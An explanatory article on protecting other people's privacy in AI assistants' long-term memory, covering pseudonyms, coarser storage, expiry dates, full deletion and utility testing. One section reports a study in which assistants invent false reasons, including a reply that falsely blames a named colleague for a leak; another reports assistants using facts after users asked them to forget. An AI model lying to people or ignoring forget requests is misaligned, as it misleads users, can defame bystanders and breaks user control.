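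The test questions covered recall, changes over time and some inference, but not tasks like planning a meal for several guests, where the loss may be larger. MemPrivacy replaces sensitive facts as well as names, so Leo's peanut allergy might reach the cloud as "PERSON_4 has ALLERGY_1". If Maya asks what Leo is allergic to, the model can return the placeholder and the phone can fill in "peanuts". But the placeholder doesn't show which food to leave out of a menu, so for that task the builder would have to replace Leo's name and leave the allergy readable.

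Chen and colleagues estimated the privacy gain from how accurately their models found private details, and didn't test whether an attacker could identify anyone from the protected text. They measured speed on a data-center chip, where the largest model took about two seconds for a message full of private details, so a phone might take considerably longer. The system protects users' data from the cloud, and they didn't report results for third parties separately, so it is unclear whether the detector finds "my sister's new flat" as reliably as it finds the user's own address.

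### Replacing facts with false ones

*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "pseudonymization" differently, so it only seems to make an even stronger case for pseudonyms. It tested how an assistant should answer messages that touch on something its user wants to keep private. For example, if a user needs a day off for a job interview, the assistant writing to the manager can give no reason (suppression), give a vague one (generalization), or invent a plausible one, such as a training course. The paper calls the invented reason pseudonymization, although it has no mapping table and replaces the fact rather than a name.

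The researchers ran 792 scenarios with seven models. In each, a simulated recipient asked two follow-up questions, and another model then tried to work out the private fact. Replies with invented reasons were 98.5% as useful as unprotected ones, compared with 86.6% for suppression. The researchers also multiplied usefulness by the share of private information that stayed hidden. Invented reasons scored 0.764 on this measure, suppression 0.730, no protection 0.694 and generalization 0.664. Generalization did worst partly because its vague answers sounded evasive. Follow-up questions increased how often the other model guessed the exact fact by 11.8 percentage points for vague answers, but only 3.9 for invented reasons.

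A builder shouldn't copy this method into a memory store. A cover story works because the recipient needs only enough information to act, but the assistant uses its memory to give later advice. If it stored "Ana is avoiding wine because of antibiotics", it would suggest serving her wine at the next dinner, and Maya might not remember which stored facts were invented. *MemDoctor* found that most false values planted in a store were still there at the end of the dialogue.

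Xiao and colleagues limit the method to facts about the user, since people have some right to decide what others learn about them. But one of their own examples applies it to a third party. A user's partner asks about a colleague, James Peterson, whose employer disciplined him for disclosing confidential details. The assistant replies that the partner has mixed up the names and that Michael Torres left a memo in a printer tray. The reply got full marks for privacy, usefulness and sounding natural. If the firm employs a Michael Torres, the assistant has accused him of something he didn't do.

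Storing vague facts could still work, even though vague answers did poorly. In these conversations, the assistant had the true fact and gave more of it away under questioning. If the memory store contains only "Ana lives about two hours away", the assistant can't reveal her address however often someone asks.

### What a role and a few details give away

Maya has only one manager, so anyone who knows that a memory store belongs to her can work out who "the user's manager" is, perhaps from the company's website. SISTER_1 is no harder to identify. Removing Tom's name stops a simple search for "Tom" and makes it harder to match records about him across the accounts of five employees. But it does little to hide identities from Maya's relatives and colleagues, who are also the people most likely to care about the contents.

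Strangers have to do more work to identify someone behind a pseudonym, but AI makes it easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents data without names and had them look for matching public evidence. Given very little data per person from a well-known set of film ratings, the agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. The agents also traced some redacted conversations between people and AI systems to specific individuals. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) warns people who post under a lasting username that each detail they add raises the chance of someone identifying them. SISTER_1 is in effect a lasting username for Ana, so each detail Maya adds about her makes her easier to identify.

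Anonymization tools may give the least protection to people who are not the main subject of a text. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assessed anonymization person by person in 675 legal and online documents. Even when tools masked over 90% of the passages with personal information, as little as 33% of a person's information stayed protected from inference. When a tool focused on one person, the others in the document remained substantially more exposed. A tool built to protect Maya could likewise leave Ana and Tom exposed.

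### Keeping a running score

Panjwani's CAMP tries to catch this build-up during a conversation. It gives each type of detail a weight, such as 0.6 for a person's name, 0.5 for a location, 0.3 for an organization and 0.85 for a medical condition. The score is:

exposure = sum over all types seen so far of weight × (1 + 0.3 × number of other types seen)

Each new type therefore adds its own weight and also makes all the earlier ones count for more. When the score reaches a threshold, by default 2.0 in this example, CAMP replaces the personal details in the whole conversation with invented ones before sending it to the model again, and restores the originals in the answer. If Maya gradually mentions details about Tom, the score rises as follows:

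| Details mentioned | Sum of weights | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Name and employer | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.17 |
| Name, employer and city | 1.40 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| Name and medical condition | 1.45 | 1.3 | 1.89 |

The third row triggers the replacement, but the last doesn't, even though "Tom has depression" is the fact Tom would most want to hide. A threshold of 1.5, which Panjwani also tested, would trigger it there too. The weights are one researcher's choices, and the paper reports no test of them against how often people can actually be identified.

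In four invented conversations of 7 to 10 turns, CAMP intervened between turn 2 and turn 5. Panjwani reports that it left no types of detail exposed, while a tool that checked each message separately left three to six exposed. But CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. Rewriting the history protects later requests, but by then the provider has already received Maya's earlier messages.

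CAMP would need several changes to protect third parties in a memory store. It keeps one score for the whole conversation, so Ana's health and Tom's employer would count together. A builder would need to keep a separate score for each person across conversations. The score would also have to include relations, since "my manager" identifies Tom but adds nothing to CAMP's total. CAMP also doesn't detect implied details, such as an employer that is obvious from a description of the workplace.

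### What facts reveal without a name

The software could go further and remove every clue it can find before saving. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested this with 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes from US census data, such as age, occupation and number of children at home. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant, which saved a summary after each one. A model then read the accumulated summaries and tried to infer the attributes.

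The table shows averages for two open models. Coherence measures, on a five-point scale, how well the assistant's replies follow on from earlier conversations.

| Setting | Attributes inferred correctly | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant can't consult its memory | 53% | 3.2 |
| Assistant consults ordinary memory | 58% | 4.5 |
| Software anonymizes each summary before saving | 51% | 3.5 |
| Assistant avoids mentioning attributes | 53% | 4.2 |

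Anonymizing the summaries reduced correct inferences by only seven percentage points, to 51%, and removed most of memory's benefit to coherence. Not all of the remaining correct inferences reflect leaked information, because several attributes have only two or three possible values, which a model can often guess. Still, the anonymizer removed indirect clues as well as explicit facts, so replacing only names would probably reduce correct inferences even less.

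A simple instruction in the assistant's prompt worked almost as well and kept most of the coherence. It told the assistant not to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless the user brought them up. The researchers found that an assistant with memory tends to repeat earlier details, which users then confirm or leave uncorrected, and the next summary records them again. The same could happen with Tom. If the assistant writes "Since Tom is in treatment, keep the meeting short", Maya may reply that he will be away until May, and the assistant then stores another detail about his health. Kaneko and colleagues didn't test conversations about other people's secrets, but a builder could easily extend the instruction to cover these. It should still let the assistant use practical facts, such as Ana's diet, without being asked.

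The second October study, *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tested what an assistant reveals to outsiders. The researchers gave five leading models memories that pointed to one sensitive fact about the user, such as diabetes or pregnancy, and had them answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model then tried to guess the fact from the reply alone. The researchers counted only tasks that didn't require the sensitive fact, and subtracted the guesses that were right even when the memory didn't contain the fact.

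When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact. But in 21.0% of cases, at least one of its five draft replies let the other model identify the fact on its first guess. Removing the condition's name from memory lowered that rate only to 20.6%. One such memory no longer mentioned diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. When the memory only stated the fact, as in "The person has type 1 diabetes", the rate was 14.0%. The surrounding details seem to have given the model more to act on than the diagnosis alone.

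The clues to pregnancy included fully cooked food, pasteurized products, alcohol-free drinks and an aisle seat. The study covered users' own conditions, but the same clues would also point to a guest's pregnancy. An assistant that remembered these needs for Ana could put most of them into one dinner invitation. Replacing her name with a pseudonym wouldn't hide the pregnancy from her mother, who already knows Ana is coming to dinner.

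### Storing less about each person

Hiding the identities of people close to the user mostly doesn't work. A builder can protect them better by limiting what someone would learn after identifying them.

One way is to store coarser details. The assistant often needs a category where Maya has given an exact value:

| Maya's words | Coarser entry | What it still supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana lives at 14 Mill Lane in Leeds" | The user's sister lives about two hours away | Planning a visit |
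| "Tom runs the data team at Brandt Logistics" | The user's manager leads a technical team | Preparing a proposal |
| "Leo is 7 and goes to St Mary's" | The user's son is at primary school | Choosing an activity |

The exact address can stay in Maya's contacts, where her phone can find it when she wants to send a present. But coarsening can remove details the assistant needs. Recording Leo's peanut allergy as "a food allergy" protects his privacy better but puts him at greater risk. Advice about a conflict also needs exact dates.

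A second option is to split the stored facts between the provider and the user's phone. The provider might store Tom's preference for written proposals, while anything about health stays on Maya's phone. Someone who steals the provider's data then gets the preference but not the health information. The phone can also leave people out of a request. For the dinner on 14 March, it could send "Suggest a menu for five, with one vegetarian and one guest who can't eat peanuts." The provider doesn't learn whose dietary needs these are. Leaving people out works well for meals and bookings but poorly for advice about a difficult conversation, which depends on who the people are and what happened between them.

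Huang and colleagues suggest similar precautions when a message goes to someone else. The software can withhold memories that the task doesn't need, a second model can rewrite the draft to remove unnecessary details that reveal too much, and the user can approve anything that might still give a secret away. Maya could then decide whether to mention soft cheese to her mother or leave it off the menu.

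The third option is to limit how much the store may contain about one person. A fixed number of entries is simple but crude, because ten facts about Tom's taste in presentations reveal less than his job title, employer and town. A weighted score like CAMP's would work better if the builder kept one for each person and gave the most weight to facts that could hurt them. If a new fact took someone over the limit, the software would have to delete an old one or make it less specific. It should exempt safety facts, such as Leo's allergy, and anything the user has deliberately saved, such as a record of threats. The software could also set a lower limit for people like Tom, whom Maya asks about only now and then, than for Leo, whose meals and medicines she manages every day.

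## Setting expiry dates for facts about others

A cap on entries about Tom won't remove his diagnosis if Maya rarely mentions him, because too few new entries are added to replace the old one. With an expiry date, the software deletes the entry or asks Maya to confirm it after a set time or event, even if she has added nothing new about Tom. European law forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary, but the builder must decide how long that is for facts such as a sister's diet or a manager's habits.

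### Four kinds of expiry

| Kind | Rule | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Delete or ask after a set time | Tom's preference for written proposals, after 13 months | One period suits few facts |
| Event | Delete once something has happened | Ana's arrival date, once her visit is over | Plans change |
| Decay | Rank an entry lower, or delete it, when nobody uses it | A former colleague's taste in coffee | A vital fact may go unused for months |
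| Replacement | A newer fact retires an older one | "Tom is Maya's manager", when she gets a new one | Maya may never mention the change |

To apply any of these rules, the software needs more than the sentence itself. For "Ana visits on 14 March", it could store five fields beside the text:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Ana, Maya |
| Date learned | 20 February 2027 |
| Valid until | 14 March 2027 |
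| Source | The ID of Maya's message |
| Last confirmed | 20 February 2027 |

The date learned is needed to work out when phrases like "next month" refer to. The source field should point to the message rather than quote it, because a quotation would be another copy to delete. The "last confirmed" date changes only when Maya restates or approves the fact.

### What memory tools offer

According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, developers can set a fixed expiry date for an entry, and an entry without one never expires. After the expiry date, ordinary searches skip the entry, but it stays in storage. A program can still fetch it by its ID, or bring it back by clearing the date. Mem0 suggests a scheduled deletion as a second step for developers who have to purge data.

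If Mem0 can't read a stored date, it treats the entry as unexpired, which is safe for Leo's allergy but wrong for Tom's depression. It also counts days in Coordinated Universal Time, so for a user in California, an entry set to expire on 14 March would drop out of searches late that afternoon, before the dinner it was meant for. Setting the date to the 15th avoids this.

OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, has an experimental feature that actually deletes memories. In OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention*, a developer sets a maximum age or number of memories, and a background job deletes any that exceed the limit. Without such a policy, OpenSearch keeps memories indefinitely.

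Zep and Graphiti, the open-source framework behind it, store a period of validity with each fact. Zep's *Facts* lists four timestamps: when Zep created the record, when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, and when Zep marked it as invalid. The software infers the second and third from the text, so if a message from 15 May reads "Bob started working at Acme one week ago", Zep dates the job from 8 May. None of the four timestamps records when a user last confirmed the fact. The fourth, `expired_at`, is easy to misread as a scheduled deletion date.

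### How long a fact is likely to stay true

A builder can choose a fixed period by estimating how often a kind of fact changes. If it changes at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that it still holds after *t* years is:

chance = exp(−*rt*)

At *r* = 0.2, the chance is exp(−0.4), or 67%, after two years. To find when it falls below a chosen level *q*, the builder solves for time:

*t* = −ln(*q*) / *r*

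For *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2, this gives 1.12 years, or about 13 months. The rates below are invented, but they show how much the period varies.

| Kind of fact | *r* | Chance it holds after two years | Falls below 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's food allergy | 0.05 | 90% | 4.5 years |
| An adult's diet | 0.1 | 82% | 2.2 years |
| How a manager likes to receive proposals | 0.2 | 67% | 13 months |
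| A colleague's current project | 1 | 14% | 2.7 months |

The formula assumes that the entry was right to begin with. If one entry in ten was wrong from the start, the 67% falls to 60%. It also assumes that change is equally likely at any time, which is false for a pregnancy or a school year, so entries about those need an event date. A provider could estimate *r* from how often users correct each kind of entry, but the estimate would probably be too low for facts about other people, since Maya can only correct what she knows has changed.

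The 80% level is also a choice. If Leo has outgrown his allergy, avoiding peanuts barely inconveniences the family, so the assistant should keep acting on the entry even when it is probably out of date. A wrong guess about Tom's preference does about as little harm as a missing entry, so asking again at 80% is reasonable.

### When a newer fact replaces an older one

Replacement needs no estimate of *r*, but the software has to detect that two facts conflict. In an example from Zep, the system first receives a message that Josh and Jane divorced in August 2024, then one that they married in August 2005. It compares the dates of the events rather than the order of the messages, and marks the marriage as expired.

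People often say things that make an earlier fact obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work may later mention a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this kind. The researchers asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan. The best model tested got 55.2% right. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since overtaken, so current assistants may do better.

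Better reasoning won't help an assistant correct an outdated fact if it never receives the new information. Maya, the user, will probably mention her own broken leg, but she may never mention that Tom has recovered, or may never find out. Replacing old facts when new information arrives therefore works better for facts about the user than for facts about other people, which also need an expiry date in case no update comes.

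Even when the software detects that a new fact has replaced an old one, it has to keep the old one out of answers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a fixed rule that drops superseded facts before they reach the model. The system then gives the model the original sentence behind each remaining fact, because a shortened version made answers less accurate. In Maya's store, this could give the model information the filter had removed, because the message that supplied "Ana is vegetarian" also mentions the pregnancy. A builder who copies the design should supply the filtered entry instead, even if it makes answers somewhat less accurate.

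The same research suggests that models benefit from seeing when a fact applied. In an earlier version of the test, old facts carried a label such as "outdated", and removing the label lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 points. The researchers treated the label as a flaw in their test, but in a product it is a simple way to help the model. Zep already includes each fact's date range in the text it prepares for the model.

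### Accurate facts that should still go

A fact can stay true long after the reason for storing it has passed. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, wanted a chatbot to leave his wife out of a trip, so he told it that they had separated. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, the chatbot then linked both his busy schedule and his stress after a bad day at work to the divorce. He told it that he hadn't asked for its opinion of his divorce at every chance, but it "wouldn't let go of it".

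A rule based on accuracy would not have helped him, because he really was getting divorced. For the trip, the assistant needed to store only that he was traveling with his three children. If it had used the separation only in that conversation, it could not have brought it up again later. The entry also concerned his former wife, who had no say in how often a chatbot discussed her marriage. This is one man's account, but it shows why a builder should ask separately how long a fact will be true and how long the user will need it, then set the expiry date by the shorter period unless safety is at stake.

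For Maya's seven facts, the dates might be:

| Fact | How long it may stay true | Date to set |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is Maya's sister | For life | None |
| Ana is vegetarian | Years | Ask after two years |
| Ana is pregnant and has not told their parents | Months | End of the conversation |
| Ana visits on 14 March | Until the visit ends | Delete the day after |
| Tom is in treatment for depression | Months or years | End of the conversation |
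| Tom prefers written proposals | While he works this way | Ask after 13 months; delete if he stops being her manager |
| Leo has a peanut allergy | Years, perhaps for life | Ask once a year; never delete without an answer |

The filter should already have kept the pregnancy and the depression out of the store. If Maya deliberately saves either one, the software can suggest an expiry date, such as the day after the dinner for the pregnancy or 30 days later for Tom's treatment, and let her change it. A default limit of 30 days on sensitive facts about third parties would also delete some that the filter misses, but not those that the software has mislabeled as ordinary or as being about Maya.

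The software has to treat unanswered questions differently depending on the entry. If Maya ignores a question about Leo's allergy, the software should keep the entry and ask again, but if she ignores one about a friend's illness, it should delete the entry.

### Updating a fact and forgetting it

The June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory revises facts as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. OpenAI tested this with prompts whose correct answers depend on how much time has passed. ChatGPT answered 75.1% correctly, up from 52.2% for the 2025 version, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI's examples concern users' own trips and plans, so the score is at best a rough guide to how well ChatGPT updates facts about people its users mention.

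This updating makes memory more accurate without removing anything. In Maya's store, it would change "Ana visits on 14 March" to "Ana visited on 14 March 2027", and "Tom is in treatment for depression" to "Tom was treated for depression in spring 2027". The new entry about Tom is correct, but it exposes him as much as the old one did, and may do so for longer because an entry about the past never goes out of date. In the same evaluation, ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, which helps it remember Ana's diet but also makes an unwanted entry more likely to resurface.

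Automatic updates can also record events that never happened. Maya, for example, may have canceled the trip she planned for July. An assistant that knew Ana's due date might record in September that she had given birth, then suggest a christening present for a family that had lost the baby. After a planned event, the software should delete the entry or record only that the date has passed.

A builder still has reasons to keep some old facts as history. The scoring instructions in *PACMI* (2026), a study of how to invalidate outdated memories, allow an answer about the past to rely on an outdated memory, but don't allow an answer about the present to treat it as current. Under that rule, Maya could ask who managed her in 2026 and get Tom's name. That justifies keeping his name and role, but not his medical history.

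### When use keeps a fact alive

Decay can look like an automatic answer to all this, since entries nobody needs fade away. An early and influential version comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*. They gave an AI companion a forgetting curve modeled on the work of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

*R* = exp(−*t*/*S*)

Here *R* is how much of a memory remains, *t* is the time since its last use and *S* is its strength, which starts at 1. Each time the companion recalls the memory, *S* rises by 1 and *t* returns to zero. The curve has the same shape as the formula for facts that change, but it depends on how recently and how often the companion used a memory, not on whether the fact is still true. Zhong and colleagues used the model to make the companion seem more natural, not to protect privacy, and called it highly simplified.

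If *t* is in days, a memory that the companion never recalled has an *R* of 0.1% a week after its first mention. A week after the fifth recall, *R* is 31%, and a week after the 20th, it is 72%. This rule would have tended to keep Del Rosario's divorce in memory, because each unwelcome remark about it would have counted as a recall and made the next one more likely.

Current tools similarly count from an entry's last use. Mem0's *Memory Decay*, an optional feature, multiplies an entry's search score by up to 1.5 just after use and by as little as 0.3 after many months without it, but never deletes the entry. Mem0 also plans to give categories such as health more weight, so that important facts fade less. That would help with Leo's allergy, but without a label for whom a fact concerns, it would also keep Tom's depression near the top of the search results. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM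 Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible curve, which can stay high for a while before it drops or fall steeply from the start, but it also counts from the last successful retrieval.

Decay offers some protection. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) compared several rules for discarding entries, and discarding the least recently used ones scored highest on privacy. But the paper also recommends penalties for sensitive entries and time limits for social attributes, which suggests that decay alone is not enough.

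Three rules stop a sensitive fact from renewing itself:

- Retrieval never changes "last confirmed". Nor does a reply in which Maya merely goes along with something the assistant brought up, because assistants with memory tend to repeat old details and users often let them pass.
- A sensitive entry about a third party has a final date, counted from the date learned. After it, the software deletes the entry unless Maya has chosen to keep it, in answer to a question worded as discreetly as a save prompt.
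- A rewritten entry inherits the dates of its sources, and a merged one takes the earliest final date. Otherwise a background process that rewrites the summary every night would make every fact one day old forever.

Under the last rule, if one sentence combines Leo's allergy with Tom's treatment, the fact about the allergy expires with the fact about the treatment. The software should therefore keep facts with different dates in separate entries.

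### Deleting every copy

Once an entry expires, the software has to find everything made from it. Maya's remark about Tom may survive in several places:

| Place | What survives | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and profiles | A clause about Tom's health | Rebuild them without the expired source |
| Search index | A numerical version of the text, from which software can often recover the words | Remove it and rebuild that part of the index |
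| Mapping table | The link between PERSON_2 and Tom | Delete the row once no entry uses it |
| Source chat | Maya's original message and the assistant's replies | Delete them, or bar the memory system from reading them |
| Logs and edit history | The old text of the entry | Record the entry's ID and the deletion date only |
| Backups | All of the above | Delete them on a schedule, and repeat recent deletions after any restore |

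Deleting the mapping row first would be a mistake, because Maya couldn't tell who PERSON_2 was in the remaining entries, while a colleague might still recognize him from the details.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that if a forget request misses any of these layers, it changes only what the assistant retrieves. The survey found that research on removing information deals almost entirely with models' weights and rarely with the notes stored outside them.

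*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a leftover summary reveals. The researchers gave a small open model a memory containing an invented secret, copied the memory into a summary and deleted the original record. When asked one direct question, the model revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases, and never did so when the memory had not contained it. The summary was a word-for-word copy, so this doesn't show how often real products fail. In a second experiment, the researchers stored only the separate parts of a secret and a rule for combining them, and three models reassembled it in 62% to 99% of cases. An assistant that had deleted "Tom has depression" might similarly work it out from "Tom has weekly appointments" and "Tom's new tablets make him drowsy".

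When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, recovery fell to zero. They had a complete list of those summaries. The source field in each entry gives a builder such a list.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) considers a thief who steals every file, including backups and leftover database pages. After ordinary deletion, the thief could recover 70 of the 71 secrets that users had asked the system to forget. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying that key barely helped, because 67 secrets survived in other entries. The paper also reports that when version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software deletes a memory, it writes a new copy of the text into a history table.

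Their own system, Linera, builds the key for each summary from the keys of all the messages the model saw while writing it. Destroying one message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, even in backups. The thief recovered none of the 71 secrets. Linera can't help if Maya repeated the fact in another message, or if someone copied it elsewhere before she asked for it to be deleted.

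This protection can also erase many other memories. If a summary draws on *f* messages and the user forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the summary's chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When *p* is 1%, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and a summary based on 100 messages only 37% of the time. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The short notes also produced better answers. Builders who expect entries to expire therefore have a strong reason to use small, separate notes. Software can rewrite lost summaries from the surviving messages, but this takes more model calls.

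### Memories that outlive their chats

According to Anthropic, when a chat expires or the user deletes it, the entries that Claude's current memory made from it remain until the user removes them individually. Claude's older memory, by contrast, removed a deleted chat's contents from its summary within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that memory follows its existing rules on how long it keeps chats, which is hard to reconcile with entries that outlast those chats. To remove Tom's details, Maya would have to delete the topic that contains them.

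ChatGPT has a similar gap. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved separately from it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats either, and if Maya turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes three assistants using facts after they were supposed to be forgotten. ChatGPT brought up a fact in the next exchange after a user asked it to forget it. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but still referred to it because the chat history contained it. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but later replies still revealed the location. These single demonstrations show that the failure happens, but not how often.

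Ohrimenko's solution records which messages the model saw when it wrote each reply, and deletes every reply that depended on the forgotten message, directly or through other replies. To keep the number of deleted replies small, the system gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages. If the system never retrieves the messages about Tom when Maya asks about dinner, deleting the message about his treatment leaves the dinner plans intact.

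### What forgetting costs

Repeating a forgotten fact is usually a minor nuisance, but it can be a burden for someone who manages a parent's care and has to list the medicines again, or who has to explain a bereavement again. Del Rosario still valued an assistant that remembered his children needed car seats. His mother had died two years earlier, and sometimes only the chatbot had the whole account of that loss, the divorce, his children and his work.

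Expiring facts by event date can also delete events that recur. A rule that removes past events would delete Ana's birthday the day after it, and the assistant would then miss the next one. Birthdays and the anniversary of a parent's death need a yearly repeat instead of an end date. The software can usually leave out the birth year, which the reminder doesn't need and which would reveal Ana's age.

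Expiry dates do the most harm in long conflicts, where older incidents can help show a pattern. Tom's three canceled meetings in February could reflect one bad month. If he cancels three more in June, the six cancellations show a longer pattern, but a 90-day limit would already have erased the first three. The loss is worse for someone recording a partner's threats, who may need notes from years ago. The software should therefore never expire a record that the user deliberately saved. It should also offer to keep dated incidents that the assistant saved unasked together as a record before deleting them.

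*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion reversible where possible. A builder can make deletion reversible with a short grace period, in which the software hides an expired entry for, say, two weeks before deleting it permanently. Even two weeks may be too long for Tom's diagnosis, since a thief or a court could still obtain the hidden entry.

An assistant can keep a record of a conflict without using it every day. Lucy Osler, a University of Exeter philosopher quoted in the Wall Street Journal article, warns that chatbots build a story about users from old facts and can box them in. They could do the same to Ana if a quarrel from three years ago came up every time Maya asked for help choosing her a birthday present. A hidden state like Mem0's is a poor substitute for deletion, but it works well here because the assistant can leave the quarrel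 out of ordinary searches and open the record only when Maya asks about it.

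## Testing whether the assistant still helps with advice and planning

Some of what the four protections take away from the assistant would have improved its answers. Utility loss is the drop in answer quality when a builder switches on a protection. To measure it, a builder needs requests that depend on facts about other people, and a record of what the assistant still stores and reveals.

### Seven versions of the same assistant

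The builder starts by writing conversations in which simulated users mention other people while asking for something else. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses test conversations in this indirect style. For example, a simulated user asks about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The conversations should include the cases that break the protections: two people with the same name, a secret, a fact that later changes, and a remark whose subject is unclear.

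The same conversations then go through seven versions of the assistant:

1. A store with facts about the user but none about third parties
2. An unprotected store
3. The filter alone
4. Save prompts alone
5. Pseudonyms alone
6. Expiry dates alone
7. All four together

Later, the builder sends every version the same requests, keeping the model, search settings and wording fixed, so any difference comes from the store. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) similarly keeps the evaluation the same while changing how the memory is organized.

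The test has to move the clock forward between the conversations and the requests so that entries can expire. It also needs someone to answer the save prompts. A builder can script two simulated users, one who reads each prompt and one who always taps "Keep". Comparing their results shows how much the protection depends on the user's attention.

The first version shows how much memory of other people helps at all. With it, the builder can calculate how much of that help a protection preserves:

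share of benefit kept = (protected − no third-party facts) / (unprotected − no third-party facts)

Suppose the assistant answers 40% of requests well with no third-party facts, 70% with an unprotected store and 65% with the filter. The filter then keeps 25 of the 30 percentage points that memory added, or 83%. If the assistant instead answered 68% well with no third-party facts and 70% with the unprotected store, the requests would hardly depend on facts about other people, and the test couldn't show whether a protection harms advice.

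### What to score

The builder should write a scoring sheet for each request before seeing any answers. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a test of private facts spread across several conversations, is a good model. Its sheet for each task lists the recipient, the purpose, and which facts are appropriate to include, inappropriate, or open to dispute. For a menu that Maya will forward to her parents, Ana's diet and Leo's allergy are necessary, and Ana's pregnancy is forbidden. Whether the menu should name Leo as the reason for avoiding peanuts is open to dispute, so the score shouldn't depend on it.

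| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Answer quality | Share of answers that meet every requirement on the sheet |
| Third-party facts retained | Number left in entries, summaries and other copies, split into needed and unneeded |
| Facts disclosed wrongly | Share of forbidden facts that the recipient could read in, or work out from, at least one of five answers |
| Questions put to the user | Save prompts per user per month |
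| Stale facts used | Share of answers that treat an outdated fact as current |

Safety errors, such as including peanuts in a menu for Leo, should be counted separately, because an average over hundreds of requests would hide them.

Some test requests should concern people who are not in the memory store. *MemFail* (2026) gives a memory system an essay about one named person, followed by a request for advice about either that person or someone not mentioned in the essay. In the second case, the assistant should reply that it has no information. This catches a system that applies Tom the manager's habits to Tom the brother-in-law.

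A language model can do most of the scoring if it isn't told which version of the assistant wrote each answer, but people should check a sample. If the model counts only stated facts as disclosures, it would pass a menu that says "no soft cheese or raw egg for Ana", which suggests that Ana is pregnant. Huang and colleagues count anything a recipient could infer, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

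### How many questions the test needs

A small test can easily miss a real loss. If each version answers a different set of questions, the number needed per version is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 70% to 65%, each version needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,370 questions.

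Asking every version the same questions takes fewer, because the easy and hard questions then affect both versions equally. What matters is *c*, the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *c* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | *c* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 314 |
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 471 |
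| 15% | 10% | 25% | 785 |

All three rows describe the same five-point fall. The builder can estimate *c* from a pilot of 100 questions or so.

These numbers rise for two reasons. First, questions about the same simulated user tend to succeed or fail together, for instance when the software has confused two of that user's relatives. With *m* questions per user and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. At 20 questions per user and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so 471 questions become about 920, spread over 46 users. Testing more users with fewer questions each would reduce the total. Second, comparing five protected versions with the unprotected one raises the chance of a false result. Dividing the 5% threshold by five corrects for this but requires about 50% more questions.

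Detecting rare leaks also requires a large sample. If an assistant reveals nothing forbidden in 300 independent trials, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### What existing benchmarks ask about other people

Using a published test would save a builder a lot of work, but the best-known ones mostly measure recall. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations between two invented people over up to 35 sessions. It has 1,986 questions, but researchers normally exclude the adversarial ones and use the remaining 1,540, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). The questions are about the two speakers. Nobody in LoCoMo is in Tom's position, and nobody asks for advice about someone like him.

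An assistant can recall a fact and still fail to use it when giving advice. It may answer "vegetarian" when Maya asks about Ana's diet, for example, but still put lamb on the menu. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's replies respect constraints that came up earlier. In its experiments, performance on these constraints fell sharply as conversations grew longer, even though recall of simple, localized facts held up.

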